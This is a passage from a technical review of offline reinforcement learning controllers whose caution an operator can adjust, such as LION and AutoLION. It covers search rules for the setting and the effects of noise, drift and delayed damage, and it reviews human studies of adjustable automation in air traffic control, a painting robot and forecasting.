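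| Computation per action | One network pass | 32 passes, two for each of 16 steps | Generate and score every candidate | Two passes |
| Highest setting | Greatest predicted reward | No fixed limit on w | Best-rated of N samples | The new policy |
| Lowest setting | Approximate imitation | The imitator | The imitator in EVOR, no exact equivalent in GEM | The frozen controller |

Computation time matters little for a turbine that adjusts its blades every few seconds, but it could matter for a fast robot. Wang and colleagues found that GEM took about 1.3 milliseconds per action with anywhere from 1 to 2,048 candidates, because the hardware scores them in parallel, though memory use rose from 21 to 81 megabytes. IDQL, which refines its actions step by step, took 2 milliseconds with 10 steps and 20 milliseconds with 100.

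The separate parts have a clear advantage when the controller is set to imitate the log. LION needed an unusual distribution of λ and an additional penalty to imitate the log well at λ = 0, whereas CFGRL and EVOR run their imitator unchanged. In EVOR and QGF, a designer can also retrain the value function without changing behaviour at the lowest setting, so an operator who has approved that behaviour can rely on it staying the same. LION and CFGRL use one network for the whole range, so retraining it can change behaviour at every setting.

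Running the imitator unchanged also preserves its faults. If a log contains random actions, a good flow model reproduces them, whereas LION's imitator averages them out.

LION has the wider range when the log contains little variety. If an old control program always took the same action in the same state, a perfect imitator's samples for that state are all identical, which leaves nothing to choose from. CFGRL has the same problem, because every logged action is then exactly average and gets the label "good". LION can still move away from the logged action, because its penalty for doing so is finite. On the industrial logs without random actions, this freedom helped only where the reference policy was bad. Frans, Espinosa-Dice, Wang and their colleagues tested their methods on simulated robots and mazes, so there is no direct comparison on LION's industrial logs yet.

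## Simulated operators: rules for choosing and changing the setting

All of these designs require somebody to find a good setting within the range they offer. In the published tests of LION, Swazinna and colleagues replaced the operator with a simple rule, which they later compared with six other search methods. The rule works well when the return is easy to measure, but on a real plant it often isn't. Some researchers would rather leave the whole choice to the algorithm.

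### Stopping at the first drop

The simulated operator starts at λ = 0 and raises λ in steps of 0.05 until the return falls below the best so far or below the reference policy's return, then goes back one step. Swazinna and colleagues offer this rule as a conservative example and leave operators free to search in other ways. They applied it to three of the industrial logs, and used the same rule with MOPO and RvS. For MOPO, the operator started at the heaviest penalty, 2.5, and lowered it in steps of 0.1. For RvS, the operator raised the requested return by 1 or 10 at a time.

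| Log | LION's final λ | MOPO's final penalty | LION's return | MOPO's return | RvS's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reference policy, 40% random actions | 1.0 | 2.4 | −102.4 | −107.2 | −158.2 |
| Mediocre, no random actions | 0.2 | 2.4 | −70.8 | −87.8 | −86.6 |
| Optimised, 60% random actions | 0.35 | 2.5 | −58.9 | −72.4 | −61.9 |

LION did best on all three logs. MOPO's searches ended after one step or none, because its return rises and falls from one penalty to the next and the rule stops at the first drop. Its figures therefore come from policies at the starting end of its range, although there were much better ones elsewhere in the range. The table is good evidence that small steps work better with LION than with MOPO, but it doesn't show that LION's range contains better policies.

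Three of the 16 logs is also a small sample. If Swazinna and colleagues had drawn them at random, LION would have a 6% chance of winning on all three even if it lost on nine of the 16. They covered each reference policy once, which is better than a random draw, but the table reports only one search per method and log, with no measure of spread.

### AutoLION and its seven search strategies

The follow-up study covers far more ground. Swazinna and colleagues wanted an autopilot for experts who look after many systems at once and would take over only in critical situations. Their extension, AutoLION, searches for λ automatically. They tested seven strategies on 19 logs, the 16 industrial ones and the three from simulated robots, and used four measures:

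- **Final return** is the return at the λ that the search settles on.
- **Return under a budget** is the best return found with a limited number of evaluations.
- **Regret against the reference policy** is the average shortfall during the search compared with the old behaviour.
- **Regret against the best λ** is the average shortfall compared with the best setting in the range.

Suppose the reference policy earns 100, the best λ earns 110, and a search tries settings that earn 104, 110 and 95. Only the last earns less than the reference policy, so the average regret against the reference policy is 1.7. The average regret against the best λ is 7.

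| Strategy | How it searches | Result over the 19 logs |
|---|---|---|
| Inc-Con | Stops at the first drop, as above | Hardly ever below the reference policy, but the lowest final return |
| Inc-Beh | Raises λ until the return falls below the reference policy's, then takes the best λ seen | Hardly ever below the reference policy, with a final return close to the highest; much worse under a budget |
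| Greedy | Starts at λ = 1 and moves down | High final return, but high regret and much worse under a budget |
| Scr | Tries the middle of the range and other values spread across it, all fixed in advance | Best under a budget |
| DE (differential evolution) | Repeatedly improves a group of candidate values | Lowest regret against the best λ |
| PSO (particle swarm optimisation) | Moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found | Final return similar to Scr and DE, with more regret |
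| NGOpt | Selects an optimisation method automatically | Final return similar to Scr and DE, with more regret |

The rule from the first LION paper thus ended with a lower return than every alternative. Waiting until the return drops below the old level has almost no added downside and lets the search cross small dips, such as the one between the two peaks on Walker2D. For a plant that must never do worse than before, Inc-Beh looks like the best of the seven.

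Scr's success under a budget is harder to use because it may try λ = 0.5 before anyone has seen λ = 0.1, losing the gradual start meant to win the operator's trust. The regret measures don't penalise this enough because they are averages. Falling short by 100 at one of 20 settings counts the same as falling short by 5 at all of them, though only the large shortfall might break a turbine. AutoLION also optimises only return, so an operator who cares about familiar behaviour or low vibration would have to add a measure for it.

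### What noise does to the stopping rule

A turbine's output varies with the wind, whatever the value of λ. Suppose λ has no effect on the return and the operator measures each setting once. The search continues only while each new measurement is higher than the one before. After k steps the operator has k + 1 measurements, which are equally likely to come in any order, so the chance of seeing no drop is 1/(k + 1)!. This is 1/2 after one step, 1/6 after two and 1/24 after three. On average, the search ends at λ = 0.036.

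Stopping early does no harm if the return is flat over the whole range, but otherwise it can miss gains further along. In LION's two-dimensional test, behaviour hardly changed until λ = 0.3, which is six steps from the start. If the return is flat and noisy over those steps, the chance of getting through all six without stopping is 1 in 5,040. Averaging several runs per setting doesn't help, because the averages are also equally likely to come in any order.

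The published searches went further than this. On a flat curve, the rule would reach λ = 0.35 about once in 40,000 attempts, so the true return on that log must have risen, and the measurements must have been precise enough to show it. Neither the LION paper nor the AutoLION paper gives the number of runs per setting, but Swazinna's thesis reports averages over five random seeds.

Small changes in return are hard to detect with so few runs. The table gives the chance that the rule stops after one step, assuming that the returns of single runs have a standard deviation of 10.

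| Runs per setting | True return drops by 2 | No change | True return rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| 5 | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| 50 | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 309 | 99% | 50% | 1% |

With five runs, the rule is only slightly better than tossing a coin. To avoid so many false alarms, an operator could stop only when a drop is statistically clear. Accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a true drop of 2, the number of runs needed at each setting is

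2 × (10/2)² × (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 309.

If a run takes an hour, this means 13 days per setting and about nine months for all 21 settings. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with each comparison, and would reach 64% over 20 independent comparisons even if nothing got worse.

Inc-Beh is less likely than the stricter rule to stop a search because of noise. Years of logs usually establish the old level of performance precisely, so on a flat curve each new setting has an even chance of measuring below it. A search then gets through four steps once in 16 attempts, compared with once in 120 under the stricter rule. False stops become rare once λ has brought a real gain. With a lead of 20 over the reference policy, a single run has only a 2% chance of falling below the old level. But Inc-Beh also picks the λ with the highest measured return, which tends to be higher than that setting's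 true return. If all 21 settings were equally good and the operator measured each five times, the highest average would be about 8 above the true value.

Alternating between two settings would save many runs, because both would get similar weather. If neighbouring runs have a correlation of 0.8, about 62 pairs can replace 309 runs at each setting. Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient would also save many runs. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops a test that allows this when comparing two robot policies. The evaluator sets a limit on the false-alarm rate and a maximum number of trials in advance, then decides after each pair of trials whether to stop or run another. The false-alarm rate stays below the limit despite the repeated checks. The method saves the most trials when one policy is clearly worse, which is when an operator most needs a quick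 answer.

### Late effects, drift and rare failures

More runs don't help if the harm appears after the operator has changed the setting again. The industrial benchmark's delayed penalties arrive within nine steps, and each test run lasts 100, so a penalty almost always appears in the run that caused it. Wear on a bearing takes much longer to show. Suppose an operator raises λ by 0.05 every hour, damage begins at λ = 0.2, and the vibration sensor detects it ten hours later. By then λ is 0.7, and going back one step to 0.65 leaves the turbine well inside the harmful range. The operator therefore has to hold each setting for longer than the slowest important effect takes to appear, and should go back much further than one step after a late warning.

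Plants also change during the search. Suppose each increase in λ lowers the return by 2, but the wind picks up enough between settings to add 3. The measured return then rises by 1 each time, so the rule goes all the way to λ = 1, where the return is 40 lower than the old behaviour (λ = 0) would get in the same wind. Retesting λ = 0 regularly would expose the mistake, because the stronger wind would raise its return too. Retesting would also be useful after the search, since neither the LION rule nor AutoLION checks again once it has settled on a value, and the best value can shift as the blades age.

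Rare failures are also hard to detect from average returns. If a setting causes a breakdown in one run out of 1,000, an operator who makes 309 runs has a 73% chance of seeing none, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If a breakdown lowers a run's return by 1,000, the average return falls by only 1, less than the drop of 2 that already took 309 runs to detect. Engineers who know what leads to a breakdown can set limits on related readings, such as rotor speed or vibration, and apply them at every value of λ.

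### Letting the algorithm vary its caution by state

A single λ also applies the same caution in calm air, where the log may have thousands of examples, and in a storm, where it may have a handful. Swazinna and colleagues allow the operator to choose a different λ in every state, but no operator can keep adjusting it every few seconds. LION's training also kept λ constant throughout each simulated run, so the policy learned which action is best if the same λ applies for the next 100 steps. Changing λ in the middle of a gust breaks this assumption.

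This is a reason for letting the algorithm decide, as FamO2O's balance model does. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, argue that no fixed coefficient suits all tasks, all stages of training or all densities of data. They train a network to set the penalty for each state, lowering it where the logged actions are likely enough under the new policy and raising it where they are not. For example, if the policy turns the blades by 2 degrees on average with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the threshold is two standard deviations, a logged turn of 3 degrees lowers the penalty and one of 6 degrees raises it. The threshold widens during training. They also apply the penalty mainly to logged actions from runs with high returns, so that it doesn't pull the policy towards bad examples. They report significantly better results than leading methods on the D4RL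 logs.

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses uncertainty more directly. The method trains several value networks and measures how much they disagree in each state. It divides this by the 90th percentile of their one-step prediction errors on a held-out fifth of the log, which gives an uncertainty u that is comparable between tasks. The learner then sets a parameter τ for each state:

τ = 0.5 + 0.4/(1 + exp(5(u − 1))).

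At τ = 0.5, a state's value is the average over the logged actions, and a higher τ moves it towards the value of the best of them. A well-covered state with u = 0.5 gets τ = 0.87, while a poorly covered one with u = 2 gets τ = 0.50. On nine robot-movement logs, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three seeds, compared with a published average of 81.6 for IQL, which uses the same τ everywhere.

This automatic method still requires someone to choose a number, κ. UNIQ also subtracts κ times the disagreement from its value estimates, and the best κ depends on the log. In a single-seed test, raising κ from 0 to 1 improved the score on one Hopper log from 45.4 to 54.9 but cut it on another from 58.1 to 13.7. Upadhyay used κ = 0 for two tasks and 0.5 for the other seven, and says the choice relied on held-out data from the log. Choosing κ this way runs into the same evaluation problem that led Swazinna and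 colleagues to involve an operator.

It is also unclear how much the state-by-state adjustment contributes. With κ = 1 on four logs, the average score was 49.0 with a fixed τ and 48.0 with an adjusted one. The adjustment raised the score by 5.9 points on Walker2D and lowered it by 17.8 on the second Hopper log. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. On that Hopper log, the full method scored 59.3 in this single-seed test, while UNIQ scored 101.6 in the main results. If both scores came from the same training runs, the other two seeds would have had to average about 123, so the test runs probably differed in length or settings.

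In *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhou, Luo and Huang, 2026), an expert instead compares logged actions with the policy's proposals during training and says which are better. The expert sees only proposals that resemble the logged data, and the algorithm penalises the policy more heavily when its action is unfamiliar. A plant engineer might find "would you rather trim or hold here?" easier to answer than "should λ be 0.3 or 0.4?". But the expert in these experiments was the value function of a stronger policy, so they did not test the effects of human inconsistency or fatigue. The simplest formula for the penalty was also too weak, and its replacement has another parameter to set.

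All three methods can be more cautious in some states than in others, which a single setting can't. But they fix the level of caution during training, using the same log that made it hard to choose, so an operator who sees too much vibration once the controller is running has nothing to adjust. The two approaches could be combined, with the algorithm setting how caution varies between states and the operator's λ setting the overall level. Setting λ = 0 would still restore the old behaviour. None of these papers tests such a combination.

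### Controllers that go on learning after deployment

A more radical alternative is to let the controller learn from what happens on the plant. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy should be ready to improve whenever further interaction is expected. It needs to remember what has happened since deployment, sometimes try uncertain actions, and correct itself when they turn out badly. Training that pushes an unfamiliar action's probability almost to zero makes that action hard to recover later, even if it would have been the best one. They add that conditions may change after the log ends, making the old behaviour a poor guide.

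This is a position paper without new experiments. Ni and colleagues accept that caution suits high-stakes systems and that overestimated values become a problem again when training is less conservative. They also say that some conservatism may remain necessary, and cite LION as a way to adjust it after training. They therefore disagree with Swazinna and colleagues mostly about who should respond to new evidence.

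This dispute depends more on how much early failure a plant can survive than on the choice of algorithm. Ni and colleagues propose judging a policy by its total return over several episodes, so that later gains can make up for early losses. A policy that loses 50 in the first episode and gains 10 in each of the next nine comes out 40 ahead, but if the first episode breaks the rotor, there are no later episodes in which to recover the loss. Exploration is therefore much easier to justify when mistakes are recoverable, such as a slightly inefficient blade angle, than when they can destroy equipment.

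Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, measured how bad the early losses can be. They trained policies on logs of six simulated tasks (mazes, kitchen chores and a robot hand), then continued training on the system for 400,000 steps without access to the old log. ANCHOR maximises estimated value minus β times the KL divergence from the policy it started with. This anchor is the policy learned from the log, which may already differ from the logged behaviour. The penalty then fades on a fixed schedule:

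β = β₀ × max(1 − t/T, 0),

where t is the number of training steps so far and T is the step at which the penalty disappears. It is like an operator who loosens the limit by the clock, without looking at the plant.

The table gives average success rates in percent over the six tasks, with five seeds each. The early drop is the fall from the starting success rate to the lowest point in the first 100,000 steps.

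| Method | At the start | Early drop | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 45.7 | 11.7 | 95.7 |
| WSRL (gathers new experience before it starts learning) | 45.0 | 36.7 | 84.2 |
| PORL (keeps the policy but learns a new value function) | 48.8 | 47.3 | 79.2 |
| Cal-QL (a recalibrated form of CQL) | 44.3 | 34.5 | 69.2 |
| CQL | 41.3 | 38.5 | 61.7 |

ANCHOR's final success rate was roughly double its initial rate, which supports continued learning. PORL lost nearly all of its initial ability before it recovered, and removing ANCHOR's penalty from the start led to large early drops. These drops support staying close to known behaviour at first, but keeping ANCHOR's penalty at full strength could hold back the final result. The penalty helped most when the starting policy was already good, which agrees with the theory for reference policies.

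ANCHOR did not eliminate large drops in performance. On the door-opening task, it fell to zero success at some point, as did every other method. On one kitchen task, its largest drop was 3 points in the first 100,000 steps but 22 over the whole run, so the worst drop came after the penalty had lost more than half its strength. Cho and colleagues also chose β₀, T and a further penalty weight separately for each task, from 18 combinations, based on performance. Moderate changes to β₀ and T made little difference in the three tasks where they checked, but a plant operator would still have to choose these values without testing them first. Cho and colleagues did not test changing conditions or hard safety limits, and they warn that five seeds may miss rare failures.

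For future work, they suggest schedules that respond to measurements. *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already introduced a similar method, which adjusts the weight on imitation according to the policy's performance and the stability of training. The method avoided collapse on difficult robot-hand tasks. Like AutoLION, though, it depends on measuring performance well, so noise, delays and drift affect it.

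Continued learning also makes an operator's experience with a setting less useful. In LION, λ = 0.3 gives the same policy next month as it does today, but in a controller that keeps learning, the same penalty can produce different behaviour a week later. Raising the penalty again pulls the policy back only gradually, through more training. To allow an immediate return, the designer would have to store a frozen copy of the original policy and let the operator switch to it.

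## Experiments with people who adjust an automated system

A limited search found no experiments in which people adjusted a proximity setting on a policy learned from logs. Tests with rules and programs can't show how well people would use such a setting, because people get tired, misread gauges and may dislike how a machine sounds. Swazinna and colleagues expect that staying close to a known solution will create trust, but they could not measure trust because a rule took the operator's place.

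Researchers have studied parts of this arrangement separately. In *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 12 participants gave commands with their eyes through an interface that had learned from 94,100 logged steps, all recorded by the paper's first author. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used policies learned from logs to support people making decisions, some designed to promote accurate decisions and others to teach the person. Both studies tested the policies rather than a setting that people could adjust.

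*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses a parameter Δ to set how far a policy may depart from demonstrations, which came from 20 participants in three simulated tasks. Setting Δ to 0 gives plain behaviour cloning. As Δ increased, performance improved and then declined, much like LION's return on the industrial benchmark. This evidence is useful because the data came from people, unlike LION's logs, which programs produced. Designers choose Δ, and the paper recommends that they start low and increase it gradually.

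People can also change a policy by teaching it. In *InterPReT* (2026), 34 people without special training taught a simulated car to drive by demonstration. Some of them demonstrated the track piece by piece because they couldn't reliably finish a lap. An operator with a proximity setting must be able to recognise good control but doesn't have to demonstrate it.

### Familiar advice in air traffic control

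LION's claim about trust depends on people preferring behaviour they know. The closest test comes from air traffic control. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close, an air traffic controller has to turn one of them, and a computer can suggest which one and by how much. In the MUFASA project, half of the suggestions were disguised replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half were acceptable solutions by colleagues. Westin, Borst and Hilburn report in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

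Operators might therefore reject even a perfect imitation at λ = 0 fairly often. The controllers may have been inconsistent, or may have disliked advice from any source. To test the first explanation, Westin and colleagues had 14 controllers solve the same conflict four times, hidden among other traffic. Ten solved it the same way every time by at least one standard, such as always acting on the same aircraft. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Whether behaviour counts as familiar thus depends on the standard used. LION uses the squared difference between actions, which treats a left turn and a right turn as very different even if an operator regards both as "let the other one pass first".

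The benefit of familiar advice was small in this follow-up. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* likewise reports that nine trainees more often accepted advice that matched their own style, but the effect was not statistically significant.

A later experiment compared imitation with optimisation directly. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recorded how 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden solved conflicts, then gave them advice from three kinds of model. A personal model imitated the individual controller, a group model imitated the whole group, and an optimised model minimised detours while keeping aircraft apart. The personal and optimised models correspond roughly to λ = 0 and λ = 1. The researchers chose which model gave the advice, and the controllers could accept or change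 each suggestion. The table shows how far, in nautical miles, the controllers moved the separation between the aircraft from the advised value in one of the two conflicts tested.

| Location | Personal | Group | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

The Swedish controllers changed the personal advice least, as LION's argument would predict, although the differences between individual pairs of models were not significant in that group. The Italian controllers changed the optimised advice least, but they also rated it as more similar to their own solutions than the personal advice. The personal models had therefore probably failed to capture their habits. Each of these models relied on only six solutions per conflict, and most controllers varied their solutions. The Italian result is therefore weak evidence against the importance of familiarity,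 but it does show that a model built to imitate a person can still be unfamiliar to them.

Explanations didn't reliably increase acceptance. Showing controllers the separation a model was aiming for helped them notice when they preferred a different one. Those whose preferred separation was close to the optimised model's generally responded better to its advice. Westin and colleagues therefore suggest letting controllers tune an optimising system, with the separation margin as the most promising parameter. Controllers already think in nautical miles of separation, so they could predict the effect of this setting more easily than that of λ. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (Renkhoff, Ternus and Guleria, 2025) also discusses the balance between personalised advice and operational efficiency.

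### Changing the style of a painting robot

In an experiment with a painting robot, people adjusted a learned policy while it ran, using sliders whose physical effects they could see. Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) developed the method, ACORD (Adjustable Control Of RL Dynamics), in *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*. The designer chooses features of the robot's behaviour, such as its speed, and gives each a slider k between 0 and 1. The policy takes the slider positions as extra inputs, as LION's policy does with λ, but it learns by trial and error in a simulator rather than from logs. The sliders set features of the behaviour, not its distance from a reference policy.

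During training, a second network observes the feature and guesses the slider's position. As long as the robot makes progress and avoids failure, the policy earns a reward of

−log |guess − k|,

averaged over the sliders. If the speed slider is at 0.8 and the robot's speed leads to a guess of 0.7, the reward is 2.3. A guess of 0.3 earns only 0.7. The policy therefore learns to make its speed reveal the slider's position. The second network also gets credit for spreading its guesses over a wide range, which encourages the policy to use the whole slider. LION's objective has no such term, and neither does that of λ-TD3+BC, whose dial had almost no effect on the industrial benchmark.

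During training, ACORD also moves the sliders at random about every half episode, so its policy, unlike LION's, learns to respond to changes partway through an episode. In a test with a simulated walking robot, ACORD avoided falls about 94% of the time across many slider positions. It is designed to complete the task at every setting, but doesn't guarantee this.

In the main experiment, a robot arm traced a house and a heart with a paintbrush. Sheidlower and colleagues recruited 24 people and excluded one who ignored the robot. Each of the remaining 23 painted both shapes under three conditions, in varying order. The conditions differed only in how the painting style was controlled, and the robot moved across the paper the same way in all three.

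| Condition | What the person controlled | Agreed that they had control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | One of six fixed styles, chosen before painting | 30% |
| Shared autonomy | Brush height and angle by joystick, with help towards whichever style the system inferred | 73% |
| ACORD | Brush height and angle by two sliders, during painting | 82% |

Participants also rated their workload and how well they could express themselves, and ranked the three conditions. Of the 23 participants, 83% preferred ACORD to plain reinforcement learning, with a Bayes factor of 17, meaning the data were 17 times more likely if there was a real preference than if there was none. The evidence that ACORD gave a greater feeling of control than shared autonomy was very weak, with a Bayes factor of 2. ACORD and shared autonomy were both much more mentally demanding than plain reinforcement learning,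 and some participants disliked looking back and forth between the sliders and the robot. A turbine operator watching a dial and several gauges could have the same problem.

The researchers also measured the paintings. After they corrected for shifts and rotations, plain reinforcement learning had traced the shapes most consistently, with ACORD second overall. Without that correction, the paintings made with ACORD and shared autonomy covered more of the printed outline. Drag on the bristles had pushed the brush slightly off course under plain reinforcement learning, and the researchers conclude that people used their extra control to compensate. But pressing the brush down also widens the stroke, which covers more of the line even if nobody has noticed the offset, so the result is not clear evidence that operators can correct faults the designer missed.

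The comparison doesn't isolate the value of adjusting a policy at runtime, because the plain condition offered fewer styles than ACORD and fixed the choice in advance. A fairer comparison would let people set ACORD's sliders once, before the robot starts. Mistakes also matter less in painting, since an odd stroke may be what the person wanted. People can see each slider's effect within seconds, while a change in λ may take hundreds of runs to show in the return.

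### Choosing an algorithm that people can modify

People may also be more willing to adopt an automated system if they can change what it does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this with forecasts in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned a bonus for accurate forecasts.

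In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory made 20 forecasts each. One group had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, and only 32% chose the model. In a second group, who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose the model. In a third, who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely, 73% did. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them freely. All three groups with some control made smaller errors than the group that could not change the model's forecasts.

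The second study, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed (percentiles) | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 | 71% | 5.00 |

Almost as many people chose the algorithm when their adjustments were limited to 2 as when the limit was 10, and people did not adjust as much as they were allowed to. Further studies in the paper's supplement replicated the main effect with another forecasting task, and the insensitivity to the limit with a different form of control. In another supplementary study, permission to adjust raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The effect therefore seems to apply to imperfect advice in general.

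In the third study, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make two rounds of 10 forecasts. They assigned a method at random in the first round, showed people their errors, and then let them choose a method for the second. The average errors in the second round were:

- 17.90 percentiles for people who adjusted the model by up to 10
- 18.20 for people who used the model unchanged
- 20.25 for people who adjusted it without a limit
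- 24.50 for people who relied on their own forecasts.

People chose their own method in this round, so differences in ability may explain part of the gap. In the first round, which doesn't have this problem, people who adjusted the model freely made larger errors than people who had to use it unchanged. Letting people modify the model therefore improved overall accuracy because more people used it, not because their changes improved its forecasts.

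Having some control also made people more willing to give it up later. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. This is encouraging for LION's idea of winning an operator's trust gradually. But part of the difference may be because the people who had not been able to adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, and so had received no feedback on their errors.

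Changing the proximity setting, λ, can be riskier than correcting a forecast. If people can adjust a forecast by at most 2 percentiles, they can add at most 2 percentiles of error, and one bad forecast doesn't alter the next student's score. The effects of a small change in λ have no such limit, because it alters the rule that produces every later action. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 eliminated nearly all of one robot's performance. Even though a narrow range of adjustments was harmless in forecasting, a designer can't assume that a narrow range of λ is safe.

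The participants were also mostly young adults or online workers rather than professional forecasters. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that experienced professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. Plant operators may therefore be slower to raise λ than volunteers in a laboratory. They may sometimes be right to hold back, because they can know things that the log doesn't contain. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that large adjustments can help when a forecaster has important information that the model lacks.

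### Settings that have no effect

If people are almost as happy with a little control as with a lot, they might also be happy with a dial that does nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues studied this in *The Illusion of Control* (2018), using settings for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. They also tended to blame themselves when a setting didn't do what they expected.

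This makes reported trust weak evidence that a control works. Suppose 80% of operators with a working dial and 75% of those with a disconnected one would say they feel in control. If the two kinds of dial were equally likely to begin with, an operator's report of feeling in control raises the probability that the dial works only from 50% to about 52%. Operators might therefore rate λ-TD3+BC's dial favourably even though it is unresponsive.

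The risk of a placebo effect is smaller when people can easily see what a control does. A participant who moves ACORD's height slider sees the stroke get wider, so a placebo effect is unlikely to explain the whole result, although the study did not check this with a disconnected slider. A proximity setting is more like the news feed, because an operator who expects an improvement after turning the dial will often mistake ordinary variation in the wind for one.

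### Sharing and switching control

Some systems have a number that balances a person's commands against the actions a machine rates highest. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a machine that considers only actions with a high enough estimated value and picks the one closest to the person's command. A tolerance α sets the threshold. At α = 1 the machine follows every command, and at α = 0 it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

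The three-action example shows how this could go wrong. The estimated values are 0 for leaving the blades alone, 1 for trimming and an inflated 2 for hard pitching. Suppose the operator commands the controller to leave the blades alone. At α = 0.5, an action needs an estimated value of at least 1, which rules out the command, so the controller trims instead. At α = 0.4, the minimum is 1.2, which also rules out trimming, so the controller pitches the blades hard despite the command.

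*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda et al., 2023) uses a model trained on demonstrations instead of a value function. It adds noise to the person's action, and the model turns the result back into a plausible action. With no noise the person's action stays the same, and with enough noise it no longer affects the result. The amount of noise is a kind of proximity setting, because adding more pulls actions closer to demonstrated behaviour. But the method starts from a live command, so the person has to keep steering, whereas LION's operator sets λ and lets the controller run. In both of these studies, the researchers rather than the participants chose the balance.

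Other systems let people take over completely. In one part of *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), 10 people watched three simulated robots insert pegs and took over whenever they thought it necessary. An operator of several turbines would similarly have to decide which one needs attention. Taking over gives a person direct control of the robot, whereas turning λ down only returns the controller to imitating earlier behaviour.

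Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, studied how trust develops with practice. Twenty people guided a simulated rescue robot through a damaged building, and could drive it themselves or let it navigate. For half of them, the robot could also switch between these modes itself. Everyone had 20 to 25 minutes of training and had to complete a practice course without a collision. They then did the same task five times. Each time, the researchers added noise to the robot's distance sensor for 30 seconds, and separately gave the person a distracting puzzle for 30 seconds.

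Trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale in the group whose robot could switch modes, and from 4.35 to 4.55 in the other group. Only the first increase was statistically significant. This doesn't establish that trust changed differently in the two groups, since the increases were 0.3 and 0.2 points and each group had only 10 people. The ratings also started near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise.

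Understanding may be more useful to measure than trust. When the robot could switch modes, people who reported a better shared understanding with it finished faster and switched modes less often, while trust in the robot was unrelated to speed. Their reported understanding kept rising over the five trials, from 4.15 to 4.8, so 25 minutes of training had not been enough for it to level off. The effects of λ are harder to see than those of a driving mode, and operators may need considerably longer to learn them.

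Chiou and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people abandoned autonomous driving faster than they returned to it after its reliability improved. Similarly, operators who have one bad experience at λ = 0.4 may stay at a low setting long after the designer has fixed the cause.

### An experiment that would test the proximity setting

A direct test could use LION's published code and the industrial benchmark, where researchers can introduce faults without damaging real equipment. The participants should be working plant operators, who would first spend an hour with the old controller, since λ = 0 can only feel familiar to people who know the behaviour it imitates. Later, researchers would sometimes present the old controller under a new name. The share of operators who reject it would give a baseline like the 24% in MUFASA.

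The experiment would compare a working dial with three alternatives. Everyone could also shut the simulated plant down.

| Arrangement | What the operator can do | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| Working dial | Set λ anywhere from 0 to 1 | – |
| Stop button | Switch from a fixed λ to the old controller | Whether a range of settings is better than a simple switch |
| Automatic search | Watch a program raise λ, and stop it | Whether the operator's choices improve on the program's |
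| Disconnected dial | Turn a dial while λ repeats another participant's changes | How much of the reported control comes from merely having a dial |

Operators with the disconnected dial would see the same sequence of settings as those with the working dial, but would not choose the settings themselves. This requires deceiving them, so the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

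Noise limits which faults an operator could reasonably detect. If the simulator runs one step per second, a run of 100 steps takes 100 seconds, and five runs at each of 11 settings take about an hour and a half. With a standard deviation of 10 between runs, five runs per setting give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in return of about 16, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Whether an operator detected a smaller planted drop would depend mostly on luck. The λ at which each fault begins should vary between participants, so that nobody can learn it from a colleague.

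| Planted fault | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The return drops by 16 above a certain λ | Go back below that value |
| Vibration doubles above a certain λ while the return rises | Go back, even though the return is better |
| Wear begins at a certain λ but shows only ten minutes later | Go back several steps |
| A failed sensor misleads the controller at every λ, including 0 | Shut the plant down |
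| None | Continue |

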